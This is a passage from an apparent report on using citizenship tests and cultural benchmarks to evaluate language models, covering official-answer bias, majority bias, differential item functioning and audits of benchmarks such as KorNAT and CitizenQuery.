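British ministers defended the 2013 changes on similar grounds. The immigration minister, Mark Harper, said the new test focused on "values and principles at the heart of being British" instead of mundane matters like water meters and train timetables. Lord Taylor, speaking for the government in the House of Lords, said most applicants had lived in the country for at least five years and should already know practical things, such as how to contact the emergency services.

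Brooks finds this unconvincing, because the handbook still includes the date of Christmas and the fact that London is the largest British city. Anyone who has lived in Britain for five years surely knows those as well. Brooks complains that the government never explained why it kept some facts and removed others. Brooks doesn't object to history as such, and had called for its inclusion in 2011.

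An elected government could also claim a democratic right to decide what new citizens should learn. This argument would be stronger if governments consulted the public more. *A Bad Pub Quiz* reports that by 2022 Britain had held no official consultation or review of whether its test was fit for purpose. According to a critical letter published by Senator Hirono's office (2025), USCIS changed the American test with little public warning or opportunity for comment.

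#### Institutions and culture

One way to decide how much authority a government should have over the answers is to separate questions about institutions from questions about culture. Laws create institutions, so the state's account of them is usually decisive. If Danish law gives parliament 179 seats, parliament has 179 seats. Laws don't create a people's culture in the same way. A government can pay for an official list of great works, as Denmark did, but it can't make people love them, and it has no special authority on what is typically Danish.

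This distinction works well for much of most citizenship tests. An evaluator using it could trust the official key on how long a senator serves but not on who is the greatest Briton. Values questions can be of either kind. The state can determine whether a judge may wear a headscarf, but not whether citizens ought to approve of the ban.

History is more difficult because a state has authority over what its constitution was in 1953, but not over whether the people it governed felt free. The branches of a state also don't always agree about its institutions. In the dispute over citizenship by birth, the agency that wrote the answer key belonged to the administration that was defending its own position in court, so the official answer to such a question may just be the view of whoever holds office.

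### When the test grades a model

Applicants for citizenship who disagree with an answer key can give the expected answer and keep their own view. The effect on a language model could be greater, because developers may change its training to raise its score, and the same model answers questions from many users. If the test rewards the official account of a dispute, the model could learn to give that account in ordinary conversations too.

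This is an argument about incentives rather than a measured effect. Researchers could test it by training a model on official questions and answers, then checking whether it mentions disputes less often when users ask about the same subjects in their own words. The training might have no such effect, since a model could learn to give short official answers in exams and fuller ones elsewhere.

How much a model loses by mentioning a dispute also depends on the format and the key.

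| Question | Model's answer | Likely mark |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does a US senator represent? (2020 key) | Everyone who lives in the state | Wrong |
| Name one problem that led to the Civil War (2008 key) | States' rights | Right |
| Why did the United States enter the Vietnam War? (2025 key) | To stop the spread of communism, and to keep its credibility with allies | Right, unless the marker penalises additions |
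| What did Greenland become in 1953? (invented item) | Legally part of the Danish kingdom, though Greenlanders had no vote on the constitution | Right in an open-ended test; in multiple choice, the model can't add the second half |

An open-ended test with a sensible marker therefore lets a model give the official answer, describe the dispute and still get the point. Multiple choice leaves no room to describe the dispute, so a model that would say none of the options is quite right still has to choose one or lose the point.

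Disputed items are a small part of most tests, but they could matter a good deal for comparing strong models. Suppose a benchmark has 120 items, six of them with disputed official answers, and two models know all the undisputed answers. One gives the official answer to every item and scores 100%. The other rejects the official answer on the six disputed items and scores 95%. The two models know the same things, and the lower-scoring one may give users better answers about history, but the five-point gap looks like a clear difference in knowledge on a test where the best models are usually within a point or two of one another.

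### KorNAT and agreement with the majority

*KorNAT* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a South Korean benchmark, uses the population's view rather than the state's, at least for questions about values. It aims to measure "national alignment", which has two parts. About 6,000 multiple-choice questions, written from Korean textbooks and study material for a school-equivalency exam, test common knowledge. About 4,000 more ask for opinions on social issues.

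The researchers chose the issues using keywords from reports on social conflict and from a year of news. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, drafted questions from news articles, and people revised them. The team then surveyed 6,174 Koreans and collected an average of 219 answers per question, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They gave more weight to groups that were underrepresented in the survey, such as people over 60.

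A model's score on a question is the share of Koreans who chose the same option. Because people spread their answers over five options, even a model that always picked the most popular one would average only 0.450. Lee and colleagues therefore also calculated a version that merges the two "agree" options and the two "disagree" options, which raises the maximum average to 0.626. A third version keeps the five options, but when neither side has more than half the responses, "neutral" scores 1 and every other answer scores 0.

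The table shows the results for seven models from 2023 and 2024.

| Model | Merged options | Neutral if divided | Common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2 | 0.532 | 0.302 | 66.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 0.513 | 0.312 | 63.9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.448 | 0.300 | 38.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.435 | 0.315 | 32.0% |
| Claude-1 | 0.407 | 0.321 | 33.5% |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.318 | 0.414 | 70.7% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.315 | 0.370 | 32.2% |
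| *Always answering "neutral"* | 0.190 | 0.388 | – |

PaLM-2, a Google model, ranks first in agreement with Koreans when the options are merged but second-to-last under the neutral rule. HyperCLOVA X, from the Korean company Naver, goes from second-to-last to first. The ranking depends on whether a model should take sides when the public is divided, a question that surveys of Korean opinion cannot settle.

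HyperCLOVA X also had the highest score on common knowledge, and its lead was largest in Korean history, with 76% against 53% for PaLM-2. Lee and colleagues attribute this to its extensive training on Korean text. GPT-4's result is harder to believe because it got only 47% of the school English questions right, which suggests that a problem with the test procedure, rather than a lack of knowledge, lowered its score.

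#### What the score rewards

The scoring method uses the full range of opinion but still gives the highest score to a model that always sides with the largest group. Suppose 55% of Koreans agree with a statement, 30% disagree and 15% are neutral. With merged options, a model that always agrees scores 0.55. A model that varied its answers to match these proportions would average 0.55² + 0.30² + 0.15², or 0.415.

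Lee and colleagues found some evidence that people prefer answers from models with higher scores. They showed Koreans pairs of answers, with reasons, from PaLM-2, which scored highest on the merged options, and Llama-2, which scored lowest. A majority preferred PaLM-2's answer on 94 of 100 questions. But this is close to what the study's design would lead one to expect, since people tend to prefer answers they agree with.

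Predicting what most Koreans think is also different from agreeing with them. When the researchers asked GPT-4 how someone from Korea would respond, its score with merged options rose from 0.448 to 0.528. Asking about someone from the United States instead gave 0.455. GPT-4 could therefore predict Korean opinion better than its own answers suggested. A government chatbot could well use this ability without adopting the opinions, so the score for predicting Koreans' answers is more relevant to it.

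On average, GPT-4 declined to answer 14% of the opinion questions and Claude-1 declined 12%. Lee and colleagues left these refusals out. Some users might consider a refusal the best reply to a question about a divisive political issue, but the benchmark cannot give credit for one.

A body that reviews the quality of datasets for the South Korean government checked and approved KorNAT. That approval doesn't make the majority's opinions official policy, though a developer who wants public contracts may have a reason to score well on KorNAT.

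### When a nation stands in for a culture

The textbook for the 2025 American test is USCIS's *One Nation, One People* (2025). Its title expresses an ideal that many Americans share, but it is a poor assumption for an evaluation of cultural knowledge because a national average can hide a group whose views differ sharply from everyone else's. For example, Black Americans are about 14% of the US population. If 80% of them and 40% of other Americans agreed with a statement, overall agreement would be about 46%. A model scored the KorNAT way, with only "agree" and "disagree" as options, would do better by disagreeing, even though most Black Americans would agree.

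In *Towards A Cultural Intelligence and Values Inference Quality Benchmark for Community Values* (December 2025), Johnson, Reddick and Smith reject national alignment as a goal. They argue that in a country with as many cultural identities as the United States, it tends to favour the majority's norms and erase Black history. They propose a benchmark called CIVIQ that adapts KorNAT's method to Black Americans. It is a research plan and has no results yet.

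CIVIQ would have the same numbers of questions as KorNAT, but from different sources. For values, the researchers plan to take topics from Black media outlets and long-standing disputes such as reparations and school funding. For common knowledge, they would ask Black historians and educators to choose the material, because standard textbooks omit much of it. A model would need 70% to pass the knowledge part. The researchers take this threshold from exams in Black history and culture at historically Black colleges and universities.

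The plan avoids one kind of majority bias but keeps KorNAT's scoring rule, so a model would gain points by agreeing with the majority of Black Americans. Johnson and colleagues intend to recruit descendants of people enslaved in the United States, Caribbean families and recent African immigrants, as well as people of different regions, faiths and incomes. But a single score would average over all of them, and a Nigerian immigrant could disagree with the result as much as a Black American might disagree with a national result.

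The researchers also have a possible conflict of interest. They plan to use ChatBlackGPT, a chatbot that specialises in Black culture and history, to help write the knowledge questions, and one of the researchers works for ChatBlackGPT. If the finished benchmark compares ChatBlackGPT with other chatbots, ChatBlackGPT could have an advantage on the questions it helped to write.

Questions about a nation can also leave out its regional differences. Earlier editions of the British handbook named some of the country's dialects, such as Geordie in Newcastle and Scouse in Liverpool. The 2013 edition says that English has many accents and dialects but, as Brooks points out, names none. A benchmark made from that edition would test whether a model knows that Britain has dialects, as almost every country does, but not whether it understands Geordie.

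The resident who described the test in Prospect had to name the king who lost the Battle of the Boyne, fought in Ireland in 1690. The answer is James II, but the battle's meaning varies across the United Kingdom. Unionists in Northern Ireland celebrate it every July, and their parades have often caused conflict with nationalist neighbours. A model can name the king without having learned that the anniversary still divides people in Belfast.

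## Checking an evaluation for national and majority bias

An evaluator can check a set of questions for a government's or a majority's slant before giving it to any model. The evaluator first labels the questions, then asks people from different parts of the population to answer them, and repairs or drops the faulty ones. After testing a model, the evaluator publishes a separate score for each label and topic.

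### Labelling the items

Three labels cover most citizenship questions. A settled fact has an answer that anyone can look up and no informed person disputes, such as the number of seats in the Danish parliament. An official position counts as correct because the state endorses it, such as Australia's position that voting should be compulsory. A disputed account is one that historians or the people concerned reject or consider incomplete, such as a single official reason for a war.

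At least two people should label every item separately. For *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three native speakers judged whether each of 500 benchmark items depended on culture. Every item got a majority label, but this is guaranteed when three people choose between two labels. With three labels, each person can choose a different one, and such an item probably belongs with the disputed ones.

Models can help find faulty items, but they are likely to miss this kind of fault. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a benchmark on Islamic scholarship, used warning signs such as low scores from two strong models to pick 462 questions for review. Experts corrected 112 and found the other 350 sound. *Jais 3* (2026) points out about a similar audit of Arabic benchmarks that this method can't detect defects in items that all the models answer correctly. Models that have learned the official account of a war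 will give the official answer, so the method won't flag the item, and a person has to read every item to find such faults.

### Asking people from several regions and groups

The next step is to recruit a panel that includes people from several regions and minority groups. They answer each question before seeing the answer key, then say whether they accept the key's answer and why.

A single national answer can hide many regional differences, as a study of India found. *Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026) put 611 questions about everyday life to five people from each of five regions. A region's answer counted only if at least four of its five participants agreed. All five regions had an answer to 132 questions, and they gave the same answer to only 52 of these, or 39%. The usual gift for new parents, for example, was jewellery in the north, bangles in the south and clothes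 in the east and west.

The 39% is probably too low, because the researchers counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers. Five participants per region is also a very small sample. If 70% of a region's population would give the same answer, there is only about a 53% chance that at least four of the five participants would give it. The participants came from an online platform that may overrepresent English speakers.

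A panel for a citizenship test should agree more often, since laws usually apply nationwide. Even in the Indian study, all regions agreed on 23% of the questions about traffic and transport but only 2% of those about festivals and rituals.

Eight models from 2024 and 2025 all favoured central and northern India when they had to choose between regional answers without knowing which region was meant. They chose central Indian answers 1.25 to 1.46 times as often as expected. This bias would raise their scores if the answer key had the same slant.

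Foreigners are a poor substitute for local annotators. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, asked 200 people in five countries whether someone should follow a local custom or their own preference in situations such as a family dinner. People agreed with one another least about their own country. A panel of foreigners could therefore reach a reassuring consensus simply because its members know less about the country.

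### Recording disagreement

Many benchmark makers settle disagreements about answers by voting, or avoid questions that would raise them. In the multiple-choice part of their everyday-knowledge benchmark, Ousidhoum and colleagues count the answer with the most votes in a region as correct. Uzor and colleagues told the writers of their Igbo questions to avoid regional variation that would allow several valid answers. Both choices make marking easier, but the resulting scores can't measure whether a model knows that people differ.

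Disagreement between raters is sometimes the most informative part of the data. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues, 2026), native Arabic speakers from Egypt, Sudan, Syria, Qatar and Algeria rated how culturally appropriate models' answers were, from 1 to 5. Three people rated each of 9,738 answers and explained their ratings. Two ratings of the same answer were within one point of each other 74% of the time. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation that comes from the answers rather than the raters, was 0.58.

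The researchers then looked at the 50 answers with the widest spread of ratings. Each had received both a 1 and a 5, and both raters almost always gave coherent reasons. Most often, one rater wanted the answer to take an explicit Arab-Islamic position and the other wanted an even-handed account. Raters agreed least on gender and politics.

Altinisik and colleagues conclude that a single correct answer would settle such differences arbitrarily. But their own scores are averages of three ratings, which can also hide disagreement. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 average 3, as do three ratings of 3. With three raters per answer, it's also hard to tell whether a split reflects regional differences or just individual ones.

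The simplest remedy is to publish every vote. *ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark about which social norms are specific to a culture, includes all three votes on each of its 3,323 norms. It marks the 85 norms with a two-to-one split as "near-boundary" and gives the proportions, so that users can treat such a label as two-thirds certain. The other 97% were unanimous, but this figure probably overstates the agreement, because annotators only accepted or rejected a label that someone had already assigned, and the makers had removed norms without two-thirds support.

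### Repairing items and reporting scores

The panel's comments should lead to one of a few repairs.

| Problem | Repair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The question presents an official position as a fact | Rewrite it to say whose position it is | "What reason did the US government give for entering the Vietnam War?" |
| The key leaves out a defensible answer | Change the key | Accept both "citizens" and "people" for whom a US senator represents |
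| The answer depends on the region | Name the region, or accept each region's answer | "In South India, what do people usually give new parents?" |
| The key treats a stereotype as a fact | Drop the item | "What are Danish families like?" |

*Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports the last problem in some cultural benchmarks, which presented sweeping generalisations about particular populations as objectively correct answers.

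Evaluators should drop a disputed question only as a last resort, because leaving out every disputed subject also biases the test. The experts who reviewed *IslamicTurathBench* revised 78 reference answers and deleted no questions. Evaluators should also ask the panel which subjects are missing.

After the repairs, the evaluator should score settled facts, official positions and disputed accounts separately. Two models that know the same facts but treat official answers differently would then get the same score on facts, and readers could see where they differ. Scores by topic also help, because a model may do well on the constitution and badly on minority rights. When a group has only ten or fifteen items, the evaluator should publish the model's answers instead of a percentage, which would be too imprecise.

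### Differential item functioning

A dozen people can explain what is wrong with a question, but they are too few to show that one group finds it harder than another. With a few hundred test-takers, an evaluator can check for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when people of equal overall ability but from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, distinguish DIF from impact, the plain difference between groups' results. A group that does worse on the whole test will usually do worse on any given question too, so an evaluator checking for DIF compares people with similar total scores.

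A common way to measure it is the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio. The evaluator sorts people into ability groups by their total score. In each ability group, *A* and *B* are the numbers of majority members who got the item right and wrong, *C* and *D* are the same numbers for the minority, and *N* is the total. The ratio is then

ratio = sum of (*A* × *D* / *N*) / sum of (*B* × *C* / *N*)

Suppose 200 people answer a question about what happens at a Lutheran confirmation.

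| Ability group | Majority right (*A*) | Majority wrong (*B*) | Minority right (*C*) | Minority wrong (*D*) | *AD*/*N* | *BC*/*N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 40 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 8 | 3 |
| Higher | 45 | 5 | 40 | 10 | 4.5 | 2 |
| **Sum** | | | | | **12.5** | **5** |

The ratio is 12.5 / 5 = 2.5. Among people of similar ability, the majority's odds of a right answer are about 2.5 times the minority's. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

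Michaelides (2008), in *An Illustration of a Mantel-Haenszel Procedure to Flag Misbehaving Common Items*, describes how the American testing organisation ETS judges the size of such a gap. ETS multiplies the natural logarithm of the ratio by −2.35, which gives −2.15 here. It calls DIF large if this number, ignoring the sign, is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. The example meets the first condition, but with 200 people the 95% range for the ratio, about 1.2 to 5.1, is too wide to meet the second, so ETS would call the DIF intermediate. With four times as many people and the same proportions, the DIF would be large. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that this rule often misses large DIF even in large samples.

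Checking many items also produces false alarms, just as comparing many models does. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applied the method to a safety benchmark, with models as the test-takers. To account for false alarms, it simulated 5,000 sets of results without DIF and set its strictest threshold at the level that the most extreme item exceeded in only 5% of them.

#### What the ratio does and does not prove

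A ratio of 2.5 is evidence that the question is harder for the minority than their other answers would suggest, but it doesn't explain why. Briggs writes in *Differential Item Functioning* that DIF is a necessary but not sufficient condition for item bias. Members of a Muslim minority may have attended fewer confirmations, for example. The same ratio could come from a test of majority customs, where the question would measure a real difference in exposure, or from a test of civic knowledge, where it would be unfair because nobody needs to have been to church to understand how the country is governed.

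Michaelides warns that automatically deleting items with DIF can make a test less valid, because the gap may reflect a real change or difference in what people know. The US government's National Assessment of Educational Progress has specialists review such items. According to NCES's *Number of Items by Severity of Differential Item Functioning (DIF)*, the digital version of its 2018 civics test for 13- and 14-year-olds had three items with strong DIF, all easier for girls. The specialists judged none of them biased and kept all three. No item had strong DIF between Hispanic and white students. The tables don't include counts for the comparison between Black and white students.

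The method also cannot detect a bias towards the majority that every question shares equally, because it measures ability by the score on the same test. According to Zwick, removing the suspicious items from the total score and repeating the calculation helps when most of the DIF favours one group, but can make detection worse when the DIF is balanced.

DIF can also have causes unrelated to culture. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared how difficult questions were for models in English and in other languages. On average, 32% of MMLU items and 48% of the maths problems in MGSM showed significant DIF. National bias can hardly explain why a maths problem is harder in one language, so translation quality or the models' language skills are more likely causes.

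An evaluator can also use people's results to test a model for majority bias, by comparing its scores on items that the majority found easier with its scores on equally difficult items that a minority found easier. If the model does much better on the first set, its knowledge of the country probably reflects mainly what the majority knows.

#### Winke's study of the US civics test

Paula Winke, a language-testing researcher at Michigan State University, checked the 100 questions of the 2008 US civics test for differential item functioning (DIF) in a study published in 2011. The study had 414 participants, and she compared the answers of 225 citizens with those of 187 noncitizens.

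CBS News' *MSU Study* reports that 77 questions were equally difficult for citizens and noncitizens. Ten were easier for citizens, including one about the name of the state's governor, and thirteen were easier for noncitizens, including one about the main concern of the United States during the Cold War. The university's press release, *US citizenship may be determined at random* (2012), gives "Name one war fought by the United States in the 1900s" as another of the thirteen.

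Winke argued that the test should measure knowledge that Americans have and that noncitizens who haven't studied lack, so only the ten questions that citizens found easier were working well. In a fairness audit, by contrast, the 77 questions without DIF would be the good ones. Winke recommended dropping the thirteen that noncitizens found easier. But noncitizens may find a question easier because they have studied the official list, and getting applicants to study is one purpose of the test. Whether such a question is faulty therefore depends on what the test is for, which can't be determined from the statistics.

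Winke also found that 97 of the 414 participants passed one mock test and failed another, so the choice of questions mattered a good deal. USCIS replied that it had weighted its ten sets of questions for equal difficulty. Winke acknowledged that the sample was small, and most questions were given to only a fraction of the participants because each form contained 20 of the 100 questions.

The results don't measure differences between ethnic groups or regions, and they don't apply to the 2025 list. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the new version replaces some questions on holidays and geography with more difficult ones.

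### The Conceptual Cultural Index

The Conceptual Cultural Index, which Ohashi and Iyatomi published in February 2026, is much cheaper because it needs no test-takers. It compares a language model's ratings of how common a statement is in different countries, averaged over three runs:

index = rating for the target country − average rating for the other countries

The index ranges from −1 to 1. For example, a model might rate "Many voters buy a sausage at the polling place" at 0.9 for Australia, 0.3 for New Zealand, and 0 for Canada and Japan. The other three countries average 0.1, so the index for Australia is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

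To validate the index, Ohashi and Iyatomi had GPT-5 write sentences and kept 200 about Japanese culture and 200 general ones, such as "Taking milk out of the refrigerator." They then calculated the AUC, which is the chance that a random sentence about Japanese culture would score higher than a random general one. Guessing would give 0.5. The table compares the index with asking the same model how specific each sentence is to Japan.

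| Model (2024 or 2025) | AUC, asking directly | AUC, index |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.803 | 0.796 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.816 | 0.884 |
| llm-jp 3.1 13B (Japanese) | 0.768 | 0.908 |
| Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B (adapted to Japanese) | 0.842 | 0.945 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.963 | 0.956 |

The index clearly helped three of the models, but the best one, GPT-OSS, did just as well when asked directly. The test may have suited GPT-OSS, since OpenAI also made the model that wrote the sentences.

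Better evidence comes from a Japanese benchmark of moral judgements. llm-jp scored 9 points higher than Llama 3.1 on items with an index of 0.1 or less, and nearly 24 points higher on the 102 items between 0.8 and 0.9. A model trained on Japanese text should have its largest advantage on the most Japanese items, so the index does seem to measure how Japanese an item is.

The result depends heavily on the comparison countries. With Swallow as the judge, the median index of the Japanese sentences was 0.93 when Japan was compared with Brazil, France and the United States, but 0.33 when China and South Korea replaced Brazil and France. Ohashi and Iyatomi also acknowledge that they tested only Japan, treated countries as cultures, and relied on models that may be biased.

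Treating each country as a single culture is the most serious limitation for an audit of majority bias. "Families eat roast pork on Christmas Eve" could get a high index for Denmark even though many Danish Muslims don't eat pork. An evaluator could compare communities within Denmark instead, but a model's training data probably includes much less about the smaller ones.

Model judges also make mistakes when they are given people's answers. In the Indian study, human reviewers overruled 8% of GPT-4o's decisions about agreement within a region and 29% of its decisions about agreement between regions. The index is therefore most useful for choosing which items people should check first.

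### Objections to the audit

The most practical objection is the cost. The Arabic ratings took about 2,000 hours, but a smaller check can be cheap. *ExCAM* (2026) estimates that having people annotate 100 samples for cultural errors costs about €340. For a citizenship benchmark of 300 items, two people might label everything in a combined 20 hours. Twelve panel members could then spend four minutes each on 100 items, covering all the official positions and disputed accounts and a sample of the settled facts, which adds 80 hours. At 300 kroner an hour, the audit would cost 30,000 kroner, a quarter of the budget in the earlier example of a 500-question test. Checking for DIF would cost more, unless the exam authority shares applicants' answers.

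Another objection is that no panel can speak for a group. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 20 benchmarks and criticises many of them for treating a few annotators as representatives of a whole culture. This hides differences of class, gender, generation and religion.

The criticism is right, but an audit doesn't need panelists who represent their groups, because the panel's main job is to find problems. If one Greenlander points out that a question ignores how Greenland's status changed, the evaluator can check the claim whether or not most Greenlanders share the concern. But a lack of objections doesn't show that the questions are unbiased, because the panel may not include the people who would object. For their planned benchmark on Black American culture, Johnson and colleagues plan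 to recruit extra people from small subgroups and check the knowledge questions for differential item functioning (DIF) between subgroups.

Disagreement alone doesn't make an item disputed, so an evaluation can record every disagreement without turning plain facts into opinions. The survey respondents who credited Benjamin Franklin with the light bulb, for example, were wrong. *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level* (2025) gives annotators a useful rule for comparing two answers. If both could be valid depending on the context, the difference is cultural, but if one denies a fact that the other asserts, it is a contradiction.

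Someone still has to decide which facts are settled, and members of a majority may treat their own view as settled. The evaluator can guard against this by changing a fact's label whenever a panel member produces a credible source that contradicts the answer key.

### What the documentation should state

A benchmark's documentation should state what the test is meant to measure, which official sources and editions the questions come from, and which subjects it leaves out. It should also describe the people who wrote, labelled and answered the items, including their regions, languages and minority backgrounds, and the instructions they received. AlKhamissi and colleagues also recommend recording annotators' reasons. In a small community, such details could identify someone, so it may be safer to publish only totals for the whole panel.

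The documentation should list every item that the audit changed or dropped. If the evaluator checked for DIF, the documentation should also give the size of each group and the results for all items, including those without DIF.

Each item needs a record of its own. *MSQA* requires at least one authoritative source for every answer, and the record should add the label, the votes and any objections. An invented record for a question about Greenland might look like this:

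| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original question | What did Greenland become in 1953? |
| Revised question | What was Greenland's legal status under the Danish constitution of 1953? |
| Answer | Part of the Danish kingdom |
| Source | Constitution of 1953, section 1 |
| Label | Disputed account before the revision, settled fact after it |
| Panel | 12 people, including three Greenlanders |
| Votes on the original key | 9 accepted it, 3 objected |
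| Main objection | Greenlanders had no vote in the referendum on the constitution |
| Related item added | Could Greenlanders vote in the 1953 referendum? (No) |
| Last checked | 5 December 2026 |

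## Whether a good score means good answers for real users

The questions on a citizenship exam are clearly about a particular country, test one fact each, and are often multiple choice. Chatbot users ask longer questions, leave out details that affect the answer, and may act on the reply. Several benchmarks now use questions more like the ones users ask.

### Questions about public services

Citizenship exams mostly leave out practical guidance, such as how to claim a benefit. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested models on this kind of guidance in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*. They copied the text of 2,781 pages of gov.uk, the British government's website, and had Qwen 2.5 72B, a Chinese model from 2024, write questions and expected answers from each page. Their dataset, CitizenQuery-UK, has 22,066 question-answer pairs on 16 subjects, including benefits, tax and driving.

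Qwen also generated a fictional person to ask each question, with an age, level of education, income and part of the UK. To make the questions sound natural, the researchers modelled their style on posts from public forums, mainly Reddit.

The method leaves some odd items in the data. In one published example, an employer who is supposedly under 18 and can't afford to pay an employee's tax refund asks how to get help from the tax authority. The expected answer gives a processing time of three weeks, "but it can take up to 10 days" for people who provide bank details, which makes no sense because 10 days is shorter than three weeks. Three people checked a sample of 100 question-answer pairs, so almost all the pairs had no human check.

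#### How the grading works

A program first sets aside answers in which the model declines to help. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, then splits the expected answer into *K* facts and the tested model's answer into *C* claims. It decides for each claim whether the expected answer supports it. If it accepts *S* claims, then

precision = *S* / *C*

recall = *S* / *K*, or 1 if *S* is larger than *K*

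The score, F1@K, combines precision and recall in the same way as the F1 score in the Daisy benchmark. If the expected answer has eight facts and a model makes ten claims, six of them supported, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and the score is 0.67.

This formula doesn't penalise repetition, although Majithia and colleagues meant it to. Recall counts supported claims rather than the different facts they cover, so a model that stated one correct fact in eight ways would score 1. More realistically, a model could describe a benefit at length, omit the condition that rules out the person asking, and still get full marks.

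#### Results by model

The table shows results for models that answered without web search or example answers. The last column gives the average number of claims beyond those in the expected answer.

| Model (year) | Mean score | Median score | Declined to answer | Extra claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 0.873 | 0.923 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 0.847 | 0.923 | 0.2% | 6.7 |
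| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 0.842 | 0.923 | 0.7% | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 0.829 | 0.923 | 0.0% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 0.815 | 0.897 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 0.810 | 0.956 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| o3 (2025) | 0.810 | 0.960 | 0.2% | 14.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (2025) | 0.797 | 0.933 | 0.2% | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 0.787 | 0.938 | 0.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.786 | 0.927 | 0.4% | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 0.745 | 0.857 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

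The gap between the mean and median scores matters most to users. Half of GPT-5.2's answers scored at least 0.956, yet its average was 0.810. If about 15% of its answers scored zero and the rest 0.956, the mean and spread would be close to the published figures. Some of those failures may be due to errors in the expected answers. But if even half are real, about one user in fourteen gets a largely wrong answer, with no sign that it is wrong.

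The ranking is less reliable. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than GPT-5.2, a far stronger model, but Llama was also the judge and may have favoured its own answers. The judge also seems to have been lenient. An expected answer is about 80 words long, and Claude Haiku's answers typically made about 17 more claims than the expected answer did. To score 0.923, a model needs the expected answer to support at least 86% of its claims. Eighty words are unlikely to support so many, so the judge probably accepted claims that sounded right but that the expected answer didn't support.

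Models almost never declined to answer. Majithia and colleagues consider this a risk, because a person who gets a confident wrong answer about a benefit may never find out it was wrong. Most citizenship exams score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so they don't encourage caution.

#### What the errors look like

The Open Data Institute, the British non-profit that led the project, published some of the mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly told a parent that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. GPT-OSS-20B misstated who can claim Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people raising a child whose parents have died. Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it isn't available.

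The last mistake shows how a model can fail to apply exam knowledge to a user's question. A model may well answer correctly when a British exam covers the fact that Scotland has its own parliament with powers over some benefits, but it also has to use that fact when someone asks about a maternity grant.

The institute also warns that models became less accurate when researchers pushed them to be concise, but the evidence for this is weak. Majithia and colleagues repeated the test with three example answers in the prompt. Six models then made fewer claims, and five of those six scored lower. But the average over all 11 models fell only from 0.813 to 0.810, and the scoring formula favours long answers, because extra supported claims can raise recall and never lower precision.

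### Answers that change from day to day

Majithia and colleagues used settings meant to make a model's answers repeatable, but commercial chatbots are less predictable. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026) reports the first results of an AI trust benchmark from Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes giving balanced information.

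Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated rules or figures as current. Several also gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere, much as Qwen did with the maternity grant. In a few cases, the answers were clearly inconsistent over time, and one chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer.

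An exam score doesn't show whether a model gets the same questions wrong each time. Suppose two models each score 90% on a civics test. One always fails the same tenth of the questions, while the other gets each question wrong a tenth of the time. A ministry can find the first model's weak subjects and send those questions to a human adviser, but it can't do that with the second because any answer might be wrong. To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to ask each question many times and publish the results per question. Twenty-two questions are enough to show that the problem exists, but too few to rank chatbots by consistency.

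### Work inside a German ministry

Governments also want models for their own staff, who have different needs. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models for use in the German public sector on ten German-language datasets. The team works at Bundesdruckerei, which prints Germany's passports. They report that officials often choose a model because of media coverage or because it is German.

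Most of the tasks require little knowledge of Germany. A model has to summarise a document, list its topics, or answer a question about a text in the prompt. One dataset has 129 questions from ministries' web pages about three laws, and the prompt includes the full text of the law. The main risk is that a model adds something the law doesn't contain, so Dalerci and colleagues measure the share of claims that the text supports. A model could do well here even if it had failed the German citizenship test, and passing the test wouldn't stop it from doing badly if it relied on an older version of the law from its training data.

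In the summary task, Mistral Large 3, a French model from 2025, came first with 0.780 out of 1. GPT-4o mini and Phi-4, two small models from 2024, followed with 0.770 each. Large models averaged 0.757 and small ones 0.646, but the small ones ranged from near the top to the bottom. GPT-4o mini's place is a little suspect because it also judged the factual accuracy of the summaries. Different models led on different tasks, so no single score, including one from a citizenship test, could predict all the rankings.

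Two parts of MÖVE are closer to civics. In one, models state from memory whether a party agreed with a political proposition. The 4,788 positions come from the Wahl-O-Mat, a popular German voting guide, and cover 64 parties in the federal elections of 2013 to 2025.

In the other, models write talk-show contributions about eight constitutional values, such as human dignity and the rule of law. A text in favour of the value scores 1, a neutral one 0.5 and one against it 0. Dalerci and colleagues treat the score as a measure of how one-sided the argument is, not of whether the model supports the constitution, so a high score is not clearly better than a middling one.

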